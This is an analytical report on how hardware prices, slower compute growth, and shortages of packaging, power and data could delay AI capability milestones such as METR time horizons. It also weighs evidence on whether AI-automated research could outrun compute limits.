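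Time horizons have grown faster than the model assumed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though METR later lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months for METR's 80 per cent time horizon. At that rate the time horizon grows eightfold a year, whereas OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so the two did not keep the fixed ratio that the forecast relies on. The difference could be due to better algorithms, labs moving more of their compute into training, or weaknesses in METR's tests.

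The dates in the forecast therefore look too late. In the spring of 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, while warning that its tests are unreliable above that length. A one-month time horizon, counted as 167 working hours, is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. AI would reach it in mid-2027 at one doubling every four months, or in early 2028 at the old pace of one every seven months. At either pace, a compute slowdown after 2028 would come too late to delay a one-month time horizon, but it could still delay a one-year time horizon.

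### Delays from dearer hardware and from slower growth

The same arithmetic can turn a price rise into a delay. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget expects its compute to grow fivefold a year, roughly the rate at which training compute for leading language models has grown since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. If hardware gets 20 per cent dearer, the budget buys a sixth less, and the developer has to wait until growth makes up the difference:

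delay in years = ln(new price ÷ old price) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

For a 20 per cent rise, this gives 0.18 ÷ 1.61 = 0.11 years, or about six weeks. If the hardware costs twice as much, the delay is about five months. In both cases it happens once, and compute then grows at its old rate. The delay is longer when compute was growing more slowly to begin with:

| Yearly growth of compute | Hardware 20% dearer | Hardware twice as dear |
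|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 6 weeks | 5 months |
| Threefold | 9 weeks | 8 months |
| 2.5-fold | 10 weeks | 9 months |

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a hardware delay of six weeks or five months sets algorithms back by the same amount, so all later time-horizon milestones arrive that much later. More expensive memory, which could add 10 to 14 per cent to the price of a B200, would cause a delay of three or four weeks at fivefold annual growth. Raising the interest rate on a five-year chip loan from 5 to 8 per cent adds about 8 per cent to the yearly payment and causes a delay of about two and a half weeks.

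These delay estimates are probably too long because they assume a fixed budget. In 2026, many AI companies responded to higher prices by spending more. A developer that can increase its budget can pay more instead of waiting, at least while there is more hardware to buy.

A lasting fall in the growth rate of compute has a much larger effect. If a developer's compute grows 2.24-fold a year instead of fivefold, it takes two years to grow as much as it would have in one. After four years, the developer is two years behind and has a 25th of the compute it would otherwise have had. Hardware would have to become 25 times as expensive for a price rise to cause the same delay.

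World supply is already growing at close to this slower rate. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading labs' capacity has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips.

### Research with less compute

Whitfill and colleagues' result depends heavily on their second equation, in which algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute, so research can never get far ahead of hardware. They relax this assumption in an appendix by adding human researchers, and find that halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The change is small, but the estimate assumes that people remain the only researchers.

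AI systems could take over AI research and improve their own algorithms on the chips they already have, leading to a "software intelligence explosion". *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, says one of the strongest objections is that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop this, but concludes that there is a good chance it won't slow the process down. One reason to agree is that labs' compute has grown much faster than their research staff, so researchers may now be the scarcer input. If so, a large supply of AI systems doing research could achieve a lot before compute held them back.

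Many past innovations also needed little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 training improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 adopted. He estimated how many calculations and how much hardware the original research on each one used. About half would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed hardly any calculations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though researchers often still needed many chips to test them.

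These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at full scale and the work of closed labs such as OpenAI, so the true requirements were higher. Requirements also grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant number of calculations. If this growth continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, a tenth to a hundredth of the hardware developers used to train leading models in 2025.

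An algorithm that takes little compute to discover may still need a lot of compute to be useful. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is an example. Its inventors trained it on one machine with eight chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared it with the older LSTM design at several scales. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a 29th to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models, they estimate an efficiency gain of about 350-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

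If this is right, a lab whose compute stopped growing would lose many of the gains that researchers usually credit to better algorithms. But the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than large commercial models, so this is a long extrapolation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also considers the possibility that algorithmic gains grow with scale, but leaves a direct test for later work.

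Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept the finding but offer another explanation. Labs expected compute to keep growing, so they looked for algorithms that work best at large scale. A lasting shortage would give them reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. Past data can't show how many such algorithms exist, because the leading labs have never had to look for them.

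There is little direct evidence on how well research labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily one can substitute for the other (σ) from labs' spending on each. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so more researchers could largely make up for missing compute. Their alternative model accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed to test ideas at the scale of leading AI models. In that model, σ is close to zero, so extra researchers would be of little use without more compute. The data can't show which model is right, so Whitfill and Wu want to run controlled trials.

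Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up research enough for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On their rough calibration, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, the speed-up from AI that Anthropic's engineers reported rose from little or nothing to fourfold. That is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high.

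The return from each point seems to be increasing, so AI research could still cross the threshold soon. Tests by METR suggest one obstacle. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first, but gained little more once spending passed a few thousand dollars per attempt. Money spent on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer.

Automated researchers also need chips to run on. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), compute is only used to run them, so better software lets the same chips do more research. The model leaves out the compute for experiments and training, which Whitfill and colleagues emphasise. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. A chip shortage would now limit OpenAI's research labour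 as well as its experiments.

The disagreement makes a moderate difference to the delays. If algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of compute, which is about the recent rate that Barnett cites, the combined gain from compute and algorithms is 15-fold a year when compute grows fivefold and 6.7-fold when it grows 2.24-fold. The slower growth in compute then slows progress by about 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, and a 20 per cent price rise delays progress by three and a half weeks instead of six. Hardware would matter much less than this only if AI took over most of the research and didn't need larger experiments.

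### Packaging, wafers, power and construction

For a lab whose compute grows fivefold a year, opening a new data centre two months late is worse than paying 20 per cent more for all its hardware. It is therefore useful to compare the effects of price with construction and manufacturing times. The times in the table for wafers, data centres and power come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and the rest comes from the earlier evidence on components.

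| Possible limit | Time to add capacity | What buyers can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Eased within about a year in 2025 | Very little while TSMC is full |
| Memory | Most large new factories start in 2028 | Outbid the remaining PC and phone buyers |
| Leading-edge wafers | About 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4–5 to build one | Outbid phone and PC makers |
| Data-centre buildings | 1–2 years | Rent space from other companies |
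| Very large sites and power plants | 2–3 years | Split the work between several sites |

TSMC could expand packaging fairly quickly, but once AI designers have outbid the other buyers of wafers, growth will depend on new factories, which take far longer to build. The delay in getting power is hard to compare with these because it depends on the site. A company with a grid connection and permits can build years before one that still has to apply for them.

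Epoch AI argues that lead times grow with the size of the investment. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and spending $300 billion requires new chip factories. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though the figure could be as low as four months. Investors usually want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so the delays add up. At its 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

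That slowdown hasn't reached the leading labs yet. Epoch AI published its estimate in September 2025, when OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, and OpenAI's spending has grown faster since. At the end of 2025, the labs still had room to expand because the five with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent.

A hardware shortage affects other users first, as the memory shortage did phone makers, while the leading AI labs keep growing. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that hold 20 per cent of the world's compute. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world total grows threefold, they hold about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. For the labs to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every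 year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Money seems a less immediate limit than sites and power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the debt pays for Google's TPUs, and Broadcom has promised to cover many of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders without that promise, who are also repaid last, charge 8.5 per cent instead of 5.75. On debt repaid over five years, the higher rate would add less than 8 per cent to the yearly payments, or about two weeks of growth. A sudden stop in lending would do far more harm than a higher rate, and Epoch AI wrote this in August, before credit tightened in the autumn.

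A shortage of data could also slow training. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an earlier Epoch AI study, gave a most pessimistic estimate of available text, images and video that would allow a training run of 6 × 10^28 calculations by 2030. That is 120 times the largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4. If training runs grew fivefold each year, they would reach that size in three years, so data could run short at about the same time as chips.

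### Training, experiments, users and robots

A lab that is short of chips can protect its most important training run by cutting back elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that labs could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two just by giving training a larger share of their compute. But a big run needs many chips that can work together. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. To keep training compute growing fivefold a year, developers would have to train for longer, link several sites or use their chips more efficiently.

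Experiments are probably the most exposed to a hardware shortage, because they use the most research compute and a lab can postpone them without disappointing customers. Algorithms would improve more slowly as a result, with the effect appearing a year or more later. Researchers can limit the slowdown by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early, as Barnett expects they would.

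Serving users takes hardware because each answer uses computing time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Companies can respond with higher prices, usage limits or smaller models, so a shortage reduces the use of AI before it reduces what the best models can do. It still slows later progress if the lost revenue would have paid for more chips. Better-suited hardware has helped companies serve more users. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

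The time-horizon forecasts don't cover robot learning, because METR's tasks are all software. Robots need accelerators for training too, but they also learn from physical practice, which faster chips can't speed up. If a company plans to collect data with 1,000 robots and receives only 500, it needs twice as long to record the same number of hours. A late shipment of motors could therefore set back one company's robots by months without slowing language models. Simulation can replace some of the physical practice, though, and a research fleet of this size needs only a few tonnes of magnets.
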